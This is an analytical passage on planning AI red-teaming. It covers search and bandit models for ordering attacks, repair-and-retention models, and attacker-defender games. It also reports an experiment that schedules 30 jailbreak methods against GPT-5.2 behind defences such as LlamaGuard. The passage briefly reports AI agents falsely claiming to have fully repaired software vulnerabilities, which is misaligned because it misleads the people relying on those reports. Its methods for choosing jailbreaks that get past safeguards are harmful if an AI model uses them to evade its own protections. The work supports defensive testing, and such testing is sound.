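Suppose that a rerun of known attacks takes 10 hours and has a 20% chance of finding a blocking flaw, while a campaign of new attacks takes 40 hours and has a 50% chance. The ratio of chance to hours is 0.02 for the rerun and 0.0125 for the campaign. Starting with the rerun takes 10 + 0.8 × 40 = 42 hours on average, and starting with the campaign takes 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 45. If the rerun had only a 10% chance of finding a flaw, its ratio would drop to 0.01, and starting with it would take 46 hours on average. The campaign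 should then go first, even though it takes longer to run.

The proof compares two neighbouring tests, i and j, which take times c_i and c_j and have failure probabilities f_i and f_j. The expected time is c_i + (1 − f_i)·c_j if i runs first and c_j + (1 − f_j)·c_i if j runs first. Running i first is faster exactly when f_i/c_i is greater than f_j/c_j. Any order that breaks the rule contains a neighbouring pair that the team could swap to save time. Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues (2021), in *Time-critical testing and search problems*, credit three researchers with discovering the rule independently between 1960 and 1969, after the US Air Force had drawn attention to the problem.

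Deadlines complicate matters. Agnetis and colleagues show that the only reason to run tests side by side is to finish in time, since parallel testing gives up the chance to stop early. They also show how badly a simple ratio rule can then perform. In a version of their example, two testers have two days to run three tests:

- one costs 1 unit and fails 99% of the time
- one is free and fails 1% of the time
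- one costs 100 units and fails 1% of the time

The rule puts the free test on the first day because it has the best ratio. The other two tests then run together on the second day, at an expected total cost of about 100 units. Running the 1-unit test alone on the first day lowers the expected cost to 2 units, because that test will almost certainly fail and make the 100-unit test unnecessary.

The rule also requires independent tests. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews work showing that when one test's result changes the odds of another's, finding the best order becomes NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. One known method never takes more than four times the effort of the best order. A red team with eight tests doesn't need this method, because a computer can compare all 40,320 orders, but the team does need estimates of how the results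 depend on each other.

The least realistic assumption for red teams may be that testing ends when a defence fails, since developers usually repair the defence and try again. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem* includes repair for manufactured goods, where an inspector can send a failed item for rework instead of rejecting it. If a repair doesn't affect the results of other tests, the team will eventually have to run every test, so choosing the order carefully saves little. If the repair changes the whole defence, earlier passes no longer count, so it is still valuable to find the failure early.

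### Pandora's box

The economist Martin Weitzman reached the same ordering from a more general problem. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979), Pandora faces a row of closed boxes. Each costs something to open and contains an uncertain reward, and she can keep only the best reward she finds. The best strategy gives each box a reservation price, the value z at which she would be indifferent between keeping a reward of z and opening the box. Without delays, z is the solution to

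c = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where x is the unknown reward and E denotes the expected value. She opens the box with the highest z first and stops when she holds a reward greater than every remaining z.

If a box costs c to open and contains a reward R with probability f, and otherwise nothing, its reservation price is R − c/f. When R is the same for every box, the box with the greatest chance of success per unit of cost has the highest reservation price. If each test is a box and the reward is finding a release-blocking flaw, tests should be run in descending order of their chance of finding one per unit of cost.

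The general version is useful when flaws differ in severity and the release decision depends on the worst one. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, give an example that fits this case. Suppose a team has already found a flaw of severity 10 and can run two more tests, each taking one unit of effort. One has a 50% chance of finding a flaw of severity 14, and the other has a 20% chance of finding one of severity 18. A team with time for only one test should choose the 50% test, which gives an expected result, net of effort, of 11 rather than 10.6. A team that can run both should start with the 20% test, which gives 11.4 rather than 11.3. The reservation prices are 12 for the 50% test and 13 for the 20% test. The 20% test goes first because a success would make the other test unnecessary.

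This reasoning does not apply to a team that looks for flaws to repair, because that team benefits from each distinct flaw it finds, even after an earlier test has succeeded. Weitzman also points out that the rule can choose the wrong box when Pandora may open only some of them, as the example shows. Red teams face a similar limit, since their hours nearly always run out before they have tried every idea on their list.

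### Unknown rates and red teams that learn

All these calculations use numbers that a red team would have to guess. Hong proves, under mild conditions, that for any plan built on a planner's beliefs, other beliefs would have led to a better chance of finding the target at every moment. These better beliefs are simply those that put more weight on the true location, which the planner doesn't know. The 74% chance of success in the first example is therefore accurate only if the weights are. If the flaw is in B, the 52–48 split finds it 62% of the time, and if it is in an unlisted class, the split never finds it.

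In naval search, the planner may know the detection rate, λ, from physics or repeated trials of the equipment, but a red team rarely finds enough flaws to estimate it. Red-teamers found one high-risk flaw in about 1,736 hours of testing the final version of Anthropic's filters. That suggests a rate of about 0.0006 per hour, but a standard 95% interval runs from 0.000015 to 0.0032, a range of more than two hundredfold.

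Richardson and Belkin worked out how to search when the detection rate is fixed but unknown in *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width* (1972). A simple version of their approach treats λ for each class as a random draw from an exponential distribution with the same average as before. If a flaw is in A, the chance of finding it within t hours of searching there becomes t/(t + 20). For B, it becomes t/(t + 50). After 50 hours on A the chance is 71%, compared with 92% when the rate was known. The best split of 100 hours moves to about 60 on A and 40 on B, because a long search of A that finds nothing may only mean that A is harder to search than the team thought.

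Uncertainty has the opposite effect early on. The team should now begin on B after 25 hours instead of 32, since a flaw that was easy to find in A would probably have appeared by then. *On the Rate of Expansion of Gamma Search Plans* shows that greater uncertainty at first speeds up the spread of a search into new areas, and slows it only after the search has failed for some time. This corrects Richardson and Belkin, who had claimed that greater uncertainty slows the spread.

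Richardson and Belkin also derive a rule for when to give up. In the original example, the team fails to find the flaw in 100 hours about 26% of the time. A team that has failed by then has a 0.9% chance of success in the next hour, so continuing for that hour is worthwhile only if finding the flaw is worth more than about 114 hours of work.

The exponential formula also assumes that a team is as good in its first hour as in its fiftieth. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered the formula fairly realistic for many military searches but unsuitable for some other uses. He found a method that works without it. The formula is probably unsuitable for red-teaming, because attackers often need time to understand a defence before they have any chance against it.

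Suppose that class B requires 30 hours of preparation before λ rises from zero to 0.02. With 80 hours in total, the best plan gives B nothing, but with 90 hours it gives B 50 hours. B's share jumps up from zero at a total of around 83 hours, so a manager who started cautiously with 10 hours on B would waste them. The preparation time also means that no single schedule is best regardless of when the budget ends. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) notes that such a schedule does not always exist, though it does when each extra hour is worth less than the one before.

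Teams can also use some of their time to become faster. *Search with Improvements of Detection Rates* (1987) models a searcher who divides effort between looking for an object and getting better at looking. In the original example, if the team could double its rate on B by spending 20 hours on a tool, its overall chance of success would rise from 74% to 76%, even with only 80 hours left to search. The gain is small for one stage, but it would be larger if the tool also worked on later versions, and tools may well carry over better than individual attacks.

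### Attack classes that overlap

The hours model adds up the value of each class separately, so it double-counts when two lines of work lead to the same flaw. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, give a small example of the loss this can cause. A team has two attempts and three methods, which can find three flaws between them. The first method always finds flaw 1. The second finds flaw 1 or flaw 2, with probability 0.4 each, and the third finds flaw 1 or flaw 3 with the same probabilities. A team that always chooses the method most likely to find something new starts with the first method and finds 1.4 distinct flaws on average. Using the second and third methods instead yields 1.44.

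The loss is small here, but the example shows why starting with a team's most reliable attack is not always best. If broader methods are likely to find the same flaw anyway, spending an attempt on the reliable attack gains little.

Testing one class of attack can also tell the team about others. If disguised answers get past an output filter, the team has reason to think that other attacks exploiting the filter's lack of context will work too. Weitzman thought it plausible that Pandora should favour a box whose contents are closely correlated with those of the others, because opening it also tells her about them, but he saw no simple rule for how much to favour it. This gives a red team reason to spend a few early hours on attacks that test a shared assumption, even if none of them has the best rate of return by itself.

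### Flaws nobody has listed

The first example left a 10% chance that the flaw was in neither A nor B. If the team follows the best plan for 100 hours and finds nothing, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the flaw is in A falls from 60% to 18%. The probability that it is in B rises from 30% to 44%, and the probability that it is in neither rises from 10% to 39%. As a team searches the classes it knows more thoroughly without finding a flaw, a larger share of the remaining risk lies outside them.

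This does not by itself justify open exploration, meaning work with no particular attack class in mind. Unlisted flaws are probably slow to find. If λ for open exploration is 0.01, its first hour is worth 0.001 units, and the formula would allocate it no time until the team had spent about 158 hours on A and B, so starting sooner would need another justification.

One such reason is that a new attack class may outlast the present version. If an unlisted flaw would matter for three stages, the best split of 100 hours becomes about 48 on A, 40 on B and 11 on open exploration. Another is that the formula values a flaw in an unlisted class like any other, but finding one also gives the team a new class to search, which could easily be the larger benefit. Finally, a team cannot estimate λ for open exploration without doing some, so a plan that leaves it out never produces the evidence that would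 show the omission to be a mistake.

Part of what remains undiscovered can be estimated with a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. They estimated the probability that the next observation would be something new from the share of observations that had occurred exactly once. If a program has made 200 random attempts on a filter and eight of the flaws it found appeared only once, its next attempt has about an 8/200, or 4%, chance of revealing a new flaw. If nearly every flaw it found has turned up repeatedly, the program has little left to find.

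The estimate has a large margin of error. Bubeck and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any mix of flaws, but at 95% confidence it allows an error of about five percentage points even after 10,000 attempts. Real errors will often be smaller, yet the bound is too wide to be of much use for flaws that appear once in 100,000 queries. The method also requires attempts drawn independently from an unchanging source, a condition that a program meets better than a person who learns. Most importantly, it covers only flaws that the source can find. A program that rewrites single messages can try every attack it is able to generate without ever producing one that unfolds over a conversation.

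### What bandit methods add

The models so far fix a plan in advance from assumed values of w and λ, whereas bandit methods estimate the success rates as the work proceeds. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown odds. With each pull, the gambler either explores to learn more about the odds or exploits the machine that seems best so far. A gambler who explores too little can get stuck on a mediocre machine after a lucky start.

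*RedTWIZ* (2025) describes an automated red team, built for a competition, that treats each attack strategy as a machine and each successful attack as a payout. It had a limited number of interactions and knew little about the opposing defences at the start. Its baseline was to use every strategy in turn. An alternative, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each strategy's success rate that is larger for strategies with fewer trials, and picks the highest total. In the standard version, the score after n attempts in all, m of them with the strategy in question, is

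success rate + √(2·ln n / m).

The UCB1 rule scores each attack strategy by adding a bonus to its success rate, with a larger bonus for strategies that have been tried less. Suppose one strategy has succeeded in 24 of 80 attempts and another in 4 of 20. Their success rates are 30% and 20%, but their scores are 0.64 and 0.88, so under this rule the team should try the second one next, because 20 attempts are too few to rule out that it is better. As the team makes more attempts with both strategies, the bonuses shrink and the choice depends more on the observed success rates.

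Other methods strike the balance differently. *CART* (2026) presents a testing system that returns to categories with recent failures with an adjustable probability, while other strategies scan broadly. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) orders a fixed library of 30 attacks to maximise the chance that at least one of the first few succeeds. One of its methods is Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a plausible success rate for each attack, given the evidence, and starts with the attack whose drawn rate is highest.

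An exact solution exists for one idealised case, in which the options are independent, later payouts are discounted at a constant rate, and only the chosen option changes. The best policy is then to give each option a score, called its Gittins index, and always pick the option with the highest score. Scully and Terenin show that Weitzman's reservation price is the same idea applied to boxes. They stress that few problems satisfy the conditions exactly, though the index often performs well outside them.

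Ordinary bandit methods suit red-teaming poorly in one respect, because they reward a repeated find as much as a new one. Bubeck and colleagues avoid this by using Good and Turing's method to estimate each source's chance of producing something new, then adding a bonus for sources with few trials. Their original problem was a power grid with more than 100,000 possible faults and only minutes to simulate the dangerous ones.

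They also calculate how much time an even split wastes in a simplified version of that problem. If 40% of one source's possible outputs are flaws and 2% of another's are, and the aim is to get the undiscovered share below 1% for both, dividing the attempts equally takes about 68% longer than the best division. A poor early choice partly corrects itself, because the flaws it missed are still there to find later, but this helps less when the developer will replace the defence in a month.

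A bandit method can only choose among the options on its list, so the team has to set aside hours for open exploration separately. When exploration turns up a new attack class, the team can add it as an untried option, and the upper confidence bound rule will select it straight away.

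## Models of repeated repair and a responding attacker

The search models treat a defence as fixed while the red team looks for flaws in it. In practice, the developer repairs what the team finds, and attackers adjust to the flaws that remain. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model both and work out when repeated testing and repair will eventually protect a system, and how much a developer should pay for it.

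### Repairing a fixed list of attacks

The attack surface is the set of attacks someone could currently try. An attack may be a single prompt, a whole conversation, or a prompt combined with the documents and tools available to the model. The covered set contains the attacks the current defence stops, and the unresolved set contains the rest. Because a model's answers vary, "stopping" an attack can mean keeping its success rate below a chosen threshold.

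Testing takes place in rounds, under three assumptions:

- Effective repair: by the next round, the developer has fixed every flaw the team reported.
- Retention: no update reopens an attack that the defence already stops.
- Discovery: in every round, the team has at least a probability ε of finding any given unresolved attack, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

Retention differs from carry-over in that it concerns repairs, not findings.

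Under these assumptions, an attack gets through one round unnoticed with probability at most 1 − ε. Once the team finds it, it is gone for good, so the chance that it is still open after t rounds is at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one of N attacks is still open cannot be greater than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most

N(1 − ε)^t.

This shrinks towards zero, so the team will eventually clear the whole list. The rounds do not have to be independent, because ε is a minimum that applies whatever happened in earlier rounds.

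Suppose there are N = 100 attacks, ε is 0.05, and the developer wants at most a δ = 1% chance that any attack remains. Majumdar and Chavan's simplified formula for the number of rounds, ln(N/δ)/ε, gives ln(10,000)/0.05, which rounds up to 185. The bound itself falls below 1% at round 180.

The number of rounds depends much less on the length of the list than on the chance of discovery, ε. Increasing the list from 100 attacks to a million would only double the number of rounds, to 360, and halving ε to 0.025 would also double it. But a team with a 5% chance of finding each of a million attacks would find 50,000 in the first round, on average. A real team can try only a limited number of things in a round, so ε will usually fall as the list grows.

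The value of ε also depends on the attack the team is least likely to find. If 99 of the attacks are easy to find and the last has a 1% chance of being found in each round, the team needs 459 rounds to bring that attack's chance of survival below 1%. More effort on the other 99 would not reduce this number.

### Repairs that close a whole class

So far, each repair has stopped only the attack that the team reported. Suppose the team tries one of 100 attacks at random in each round, including those the developer has already fixed. When k attacks are left, the chance of hitting one of them is k/100, so the next discovery takes 100/k rounds on average. Adding up these waits gives

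100 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519 rounds.

The last ten attacks account for 293 of those rounds.

If the attacks fall into ten classes of ten and one repair closes a whole class, the same reasoning gives 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 29 rounds. If each repair works only half the time and does no damage when it fails, the total rises to 59 rounds. The failure rate would have to reach about 94% before closing classes took as long as fixing attacks one at a time.

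The saving is smaller when the classes are unequal. If nine classes contain 11 attacks each and the tenth contains only one, random testing takes about 104 rounds, because the single attack turns up on average once in 100 tries. A team that chose evenly among classes would need 29. Once a developer can close a class, the team should therefore spend its time on classes that its usual methods rarely reach. More variants of a known attack are useful mainly for checking that the repair covers the whole class.

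Some evidence suggests that class repairs are possible for language models. In *Rapid Response* (2024), the best methods cut the success of jailbreaks more than 15-fold using one example of each strategy, and they also reduced the success of variants of those examples. However, refusals of harmless requests generally rose, so a broad repair can make the product worse for ordinary users. A 15-fold reduction also leaves some attacks working, whereas the repair model assumes that a successful repair leaves none.

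Software companies have often fixed a single attack and left the rest of its class open. Stone (2022), a researcher at Google, examined 18 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them) from the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities* gives a similar share for the whole year, in which researchers detected 41 zero-days. Vendors may have understood some of these classes but lacked the time to close them, which still left attackers able to exploit the variants.

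### Attack surfaces that grow

New features make new attacks possible. For example, a model that accepts longer inputs is open to attacks that were previously too long. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that the agent mode in its Atlas browser "expands the security threat surface".

Majumdar and Chavan extend their result to this case by giving each attack its own starting round and its own minimum chance of discovery. If repairs still work and last, the defence will eventually stop each attack permanently, with probability 1, but it may never stop all of them at the same time.

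Suppose one new attack becomes possible in each round and the team has a 5% chance per round of finding each open attack. An attack then stays open for 20 rounds on average, and about 20 are open at any time. The team will eventually find each one, but an attacker needs only one that is open today. Doubling the chance of discovery would halve the number of open attacks to about ten. For a product that keeps gaining features, the time flaws stay open is therefore a more useful measure than whether the team eventually finds them.

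This also explains how the result can be consistent with Vassilev's proof, which Majumdar and Chavan discuss, that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every possible attack. Each version of the defence misses at least one attack, but a later version can stop it.

OpenAI went through this cycle with Atlas. Its automated red team discovered a new class of prompt injection, and OpenAI responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. Under the theorem, the cycle would have to continue for as long as the product gains new abilities.

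### Methods that fall out of use

A developer can learn of flaws from automated testing, human red-teamers and reports of real incidents. Each misses some flaws that another would catch. Majumdar and Chavan show that a red team will eventually find an attack if its chances of finding it in successive rounds add up to infinity, but may never find it if they add up to a finite number.

For example, suppose that only human testers can find a certain flaw, and that they always find it when they work. Starting in round 2, a manager uses them in round t with probability 1/t. The chance that the flaw survives through round n is then

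(1/2) × (2/3) × … × ((n − 1)/n) = 1/n,

which is 1% after 100 rounds and continues to fall. If the manager uses them with probability 1/t² instead, the flaw has a 50% chance of surviving forever. This manager never formally stops human testing, but on average will use it less than once.

A fixed minimum share for each method avoids the problem, as does the upper confidence bound rule, which never permanently abandons a strategy. Reports of real incidents are a poor substitute for testing because they arrive only after an attack has worked.

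### Investing before the attacker moves

The question of how much protection to buy goes back to *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which considers a firm that spends money once to make a breach less likely, facing a threat that does not respond. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces expected loss by only a dollar. Suppose the expected loss is $9 million and spending z million dollars cuts it to 9/(1 + z) million dollars. The firm should then spend $2 million, which is 22% of the original expected loss.

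For two broad classes of such functions, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Mathematicians later extended the rule to many more functions, though *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) notes that it fails for some others. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, so the 37% rule does not apply to spending on filters against biological weapons. The firm in their model decides only once how much to spend, but *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) lets the firm adjust its spending as attacks arrive.

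Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, add an attacker who sees the defence and then decides how many attempts to make. In one example, each attempt costs 1 unit, a breach is worth 10, and the attacker gives up when the chance of success per attempt falls below about 9.5%. Ebel and Mitra find that a defender facing such an attacker should generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's model suggests.

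Majumdar and Chavan use the same order of moves, in which one player commits first and the other responds after seeing the commitment. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. Their defender can pay to find flaws before an attacker does and to repair the system after a compromise.

The game concerns a single flaw. The defender finds and fixes it at rate m, while an attacker who puts in effort a finds it at rate ra, where r is the attacker's productivity. The attacker therefore gets there first with probability ra/(ra + m). A compromise lasts until the defender repairs the system, which happens at rate μ and so takes 1/μ on average. If the attacker gains v per unit of time and pays c per unit of effort, the expected profit is

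(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

The first small amount of effort brings in vr/(mμ) per unit and costs c, and further effort brings in less. The attacker will therefore not bother if mμ is at least θ, where θ = vr/c. If mμ is lower than θ, the attacker chooses the most profitable effort and the probability of compromise is

1 − √(mμ/θ).

The table uses Majumdar and Chavan's illustrative value of θ = 4.

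| Discovery rate m | Repair rate μ | Probability of compromise | Average length of a compromise | Expected compromised time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 29% | 1 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 29% | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | none occurs | 0 |

Doubling either rate reduces the likelihood of a compromise by the same amount. Doubling the repair rate does this by making success worth less to the attacker, and it also halves the length of any compromise that still happens. If the two improvements cost the same, faster repair is the better choice here.

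The attacker's effort is a poor guide to how well the defence is working. With v at 4 and the other values at 1, raising the discovery rate from 0.5 to 1 increases the attacker's effort from 0.91 to 1 but lowers the probability of compromise from 65% to 50%. An increase in attacks after a developer improves its testing therefore does not show that the testing has failed.

### When deterrence is worth its price

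Deterring every attack may be possible but too expensive for the defender. For a fixed repair rate, Majumdar and Chavan identify three regimes: the defender spends nothing extra on discovery, spends some while attacks continue, or spends enough to deter attacks completely. The best regime depends on κ, the cost of raising the discovery rate by one unit.

If both rates start at 1, θ is 4, and the defender loses 8 per unit of compromised time, the thresholds are κ = 2 and κ = 1.

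| Cost κ | Best discovery rate | Extra spending | Probability of compromise | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 4.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 1.17 | 33% | 2.67 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2.40 | 0% | 0 |

In the middle case, full deterrence would cost 4.50, more than the defender's combined spending and expected loss of 3.83. In general, deterrence is the best choice when κ is at most L/(2θ), where L is the defender's loss per unit of compromised time.

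The defender can often do better by paying for faster repair as well as faster discovery. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, attacks are cheap and the defender can improve either discovery alone or both. The probability of compromise is 58% under both plans, but faster repair cuts the expected compromised time from 0.58 to 0.25 and the defender's total cost from about 5.7 to 3.7. A red team that measured only the attack success rate would see no difference between the two plans.

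The game is less useful for choosing between kinds of testing. It adds automated and human testing into a single discovery rate, so the defender saves money by improving only the cheaper one. This makes sense for one flaw that both methods can find, but for a whole attack surface it conflicts with Majumdar and Chavan's own result about neglected methods, because no amount of automated testing will find a flaw that only human testers can find.

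### Repairs that fail or do not last

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested how well AI agents repair software. In 92 of 524 test intervals after an agent had stopped the original exploit, at least one other exploit still worked, though some intervals covered unfinished repairs. In a separate experiment, an attacking agent that could read each patch won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. This overstates the attacker's success because patches that broke the software also counted as attacker wins. Agents also claimed 12 times to have completely repaired vulnerabilities with no public solution, and nine of those claims were wrong.

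These were software flaws, and safeguards on language models may be easier or harder to repair. Majumdar and Chavan's model can still apply when some repairs fail. If a repair works at least half the time, ε falls from 0.05 to 0.025 and the number of rounds rises from 180 to 364. This calculation holds only if the developer notices that the repair failed, keeps the attack on its list, and avoids damaging earlier protection.

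Retention is a more doubtful assumption, because a new model can lose protection that the old one had. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, sent the same 400 harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, to four generations of Google's Gemma models. The success rate was 5.2% for each of the first two, 11.3% for the third and 4.6% for the fourth, so at least 24 requests that failed against Gemma 2 must have succeeded against Gemma 3. Mitra ran this test only once per model and used a small language model to judge the answers, so the exact number is uncertain.

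Mitra also used an automated method to develop attacks against each generation separately. The average success rate rose from 19.0% on Gemma 2 to 33.7% on Gemma 3, then fell to 12.3% on Gemma 4. With only three runs per model, these figures are evidence only of the direction of change. When Mitra replayed the attacks on other generations, only 1.4% to 7.9% produced harmful answers. A red team that only reran its old attacks on Gemma 3 could have seen nearly all of them fail and missed that the model was easier to attack than Gemma 2.

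Even a minor update may weaken a model's defences. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried the same 7,826 harmful requests on Anthropic's Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, using two kinds of attack. The combined success rate rose from 2.72% to 8.19%. Most of the increase came from rewording a request once to make it more persuasive, which worked 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model for the second test, so the update may not account for the whole rise.

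Older software has the same problem. The iTnews article *Poor patching creates easy zero-day vulnerability reuse* describes a flaw in WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, that developers fixed in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced in 2016. Attackers later exploited it.

Majumdar and Chavan suggest that developers keep a growing list of attacks that every update must block, along with harmless requests that every update must allow. Without the harmless requests, a filter that blocked everything would pass. They built a small automated version of this test, using attacks from an open-source scanner called garak.

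Such a list can show retention only for the attacks on it. One failed attempt per attack is not enough when a model's answers vary. To show with 95% confidence that an attack works less than 1% of the time, a team needs 299 failures in a row. For 100 attacks, that is about 30,000 queries per update, which a program can run with little of human testers' time.

### What the models leave out about stages

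In Majumdar and Chavan's theorems, the defence improves steadily, but a new stage can undo some of that progress. Suppose the developer replaces the defence every 50 rounds, and each new version reopens a tenth of the attacks that the old one stopped. Suppose also that there are 100 attacks, and that each open one has an independent 5% chance of being found in each round. In the long run, about 56% of stages would end with at least one attack still open. If new versions reopened no attacks, that share would fall towards zero.

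Reducing the share of reopened attacks from a tenth to a hundredth lowers the 56% to about 8%. Doubling the chance of discovery lowers it to about 5%. The effects are similar, but rerunning a list of known attacks before each release is probably much cheaper than doubling a red team's output.

The theorems also assume that the attack surface never shrinks. A redesign can shrink it by making some attacks impossible, as when a filter that reads the whole exchange replaces one that sees only the answer. Because the model excludes this, it gives no reason to leave a flaw for a redesign to remove, and so cannot help a manager decide which repairs to skip.

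The game has a different gap, because it ends once the defender has dealt with one flaw. Real attackers move on to the next weakest point. Böhme and Moore (2010) describe how fraud in shops fell after British banks began to require PINs for card payments, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card present. The banks had expected some of this shift, but not its speed.

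Böhme and Moore model this as a game with many rounds. A defender faces 25 possible threats and can only estimate what each would cost an attacker. In every round the attacker, who knows the true costs, uses the cheapest attack still available if it is profitable. When the defender is moderately uncertain and must choose all its defences at the start, it builds 12 and suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds. When it can add more later, it starts with 9 and suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but its return on security spending rises from 31% to 53% because it wastes less on threats that never materialise.

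When uncertainty is much greater, a defender who has only one chance builds no defences, while one who can add more later begins with seven. This supports keeping some of the budget for later stages. However, the defender learns which point is weakest by being attacked, and Böhme and Moore acknowledge that their calculation ignores harm to the public. A developer guarding against catastrophic misuse cannot accept learning this way. A red team can find the weakest point without the harm, but only as far as it can judge which attack a real attacker would find cheapest.

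Repair also takes several steps. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models software flaws, where the defender has to find a flaw, build a patch, test it, ship it and then wait for users to install it. If a tenth of users install the patch in each round, an attacker who already has a working exploit can still do 4.5 rounds' worth of full damage after the patch ships. An attacker without an exploit can compare the old and new software to discover what the patch fixed. Majumdar and Chavan's single repair rate covers none of this. The delay in installing a fix is less serious for a filter on a company's own servers than for a model that people have downloaded, because the filter protects every user as soon as it is switched on.

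Landolt and colleagues also find that releasing a more capable model to attackers and defenders at the same time can leave the defenders worse off. Giving it to defenders first helps them, because for a while they can search for flaws using a better model than the attackers have. For a red team with access to its developer's unreleased models, the weeks before a launch may therefore be the most valuable time to look for flaws in the safeguards already in use.

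## Controlled experiments on attack choice and repeated rounds

The models of search and repair use quantities that a red team rarely knows, such as how often each attack works and whether a repair also stops untried attacks. Small-scale experiments can measure both. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* tests whether a ranking of attacks made against one defence is still useful against another. Other experiments alternate attack and repair for several rounds and then try new attacks on the result.

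### Thirty attacks and five attempts

The scheduling study gives a program 30 published jailbreak methods and a series of harmful requests. For each request, the program can try up to five methods, one after another, stopping at the first that works. Its score is the share of requests on which it succeeds. Since it can try only a sixth of the methods on each request, its score depends heavily on which ones it tries first.

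The study compares four ways of choosing that order:

- Past success: the program sorts the attacks by their success rates on 50 earlier requests and never changes the list.
- Model judgement: GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reads the request, the past success rates and short descriptions of the target and of every attack, then ranks all 30.
- Thompson sampling: the program starts from the past success rates and revises them as results come in.
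- Judgement with feedback: the program takes GPT-4o's ranking and adjusts it in the light of results so far.

The targets were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2. The test requests came from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests that did not overlap with the earlier 50. On GPT-5.2, the researchers added three existing defences, one at a time. Backtranslation infers from the model's answer what the user was really asking. SmoothLLM checks whether slightly altered copies of a prompt produce the same behaviour. LlamaGuard is a detector, a separate model that classifies inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. The past success rates came from tests without these defences, so adding one reasonably imitates a new stage of defence development.

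### Thompson sampling step by step

For each attack the program keeps two numbers, α and β, which work as running counts of successes and failures. Together they define a beta distribution, a curve over all success rates from 0 to 1. The curve's average is α/(α + β), and it gets narrower as the counts grow. If p is the attack's past success rate, the starting values are

α = 5p + 1 and β = 5(1 − p) + 1.

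The past record of 50 requests therefore counts as only five attempts. The extra 1 in each formula stops the program from treating any attack as certain to work or certain to fail.

For each new request, the program

1. draws one random success rate from each attack's curve
2. sorts the attacks from the highest draw to the lowest
3. tries them in that order until one works or five have failed
4. adds 1 to α for an attack that worked and 1 to β for each attack that failed, leaving the untried attacks as they were.

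Suppose one attack worked 60% of the time in the past and another 20%. The stronger attack starts with counts of 4 and 3, and the weaker with 2 and 5. The weaker attack draws the higher number about 12% of the time, so it is occasionally tried early on. If the stronger attack then fails on three requests in a row while the weaker one isn't tried, that chance rises to 29%. After ten failures it is 58%.

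Thompson sampling, unlike the upper confidence bound rule, needs no separate bonus for attacks with few trials, because their wide curves sometimes produce high draws.

Judgement with feedback changes its mind more slowly. GPT-4o's first choice gets 30 points and its last gets 1, and the program then adds

ln((1 + successes) / (1 + failures)).

An attack with ten failures and no successes loses 2.4 points, which moves it down about two places. Results from the target adjust GPT-4o's ranking but rarely overturn it.

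### When the defence changes

The table gives the percentage of requests on which each method succeeded against GPT-5.2 within five attempts, with the first-attempt percentage in brackets.

| Added defence | Past success | Model judgement | Thompson sampling | Judgement with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 (36) | 79 (39) | 77.6 (43.2) | 79.8 (44) |
| Backtranslation | 62 (12) | 67 (31) | 62.2 (25.4) | 67 (39) |
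| SmoothLLM | 51 (27) | 54 (27) | 54.8 (26.2) | 55 (27.6) |
| LlamaGuard | 19 (3) | 28 (5) | 25.4 (5.4) | 34.6 (14) |

Without an added defence, the old list did nearly as well as anything else. Once LlamaGuard was added, the old list's success rate fell from 77% to 19%. The attack previously ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one ranked seventh became the best. The old list's first three attacks already reached 19%, so the fourth and fifth added nothing.

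The detector caused most of that fall, as success fell under every method. But feedback and GPT-4o's judgement together raised the success rate from 19% to 34.6% with the same 30 attacks and five attempts. A manager who had tested the detector with the old list would have concluded that it cut successful attacks by three-quarters. Measured with the best of the four methods before and after, the cut was 57%.

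An outdated list does not always matter this much. With SmoothLLM, the four methods were within four percentage points of each other. With Backtranslation, the old list scored 12% against 39% on the first attempt but had nearly caught up by the fifth. A team that can make many attempts per request may therefore not need to worry much about their order, unless the new defence greatly weakens the attacks it tries first.

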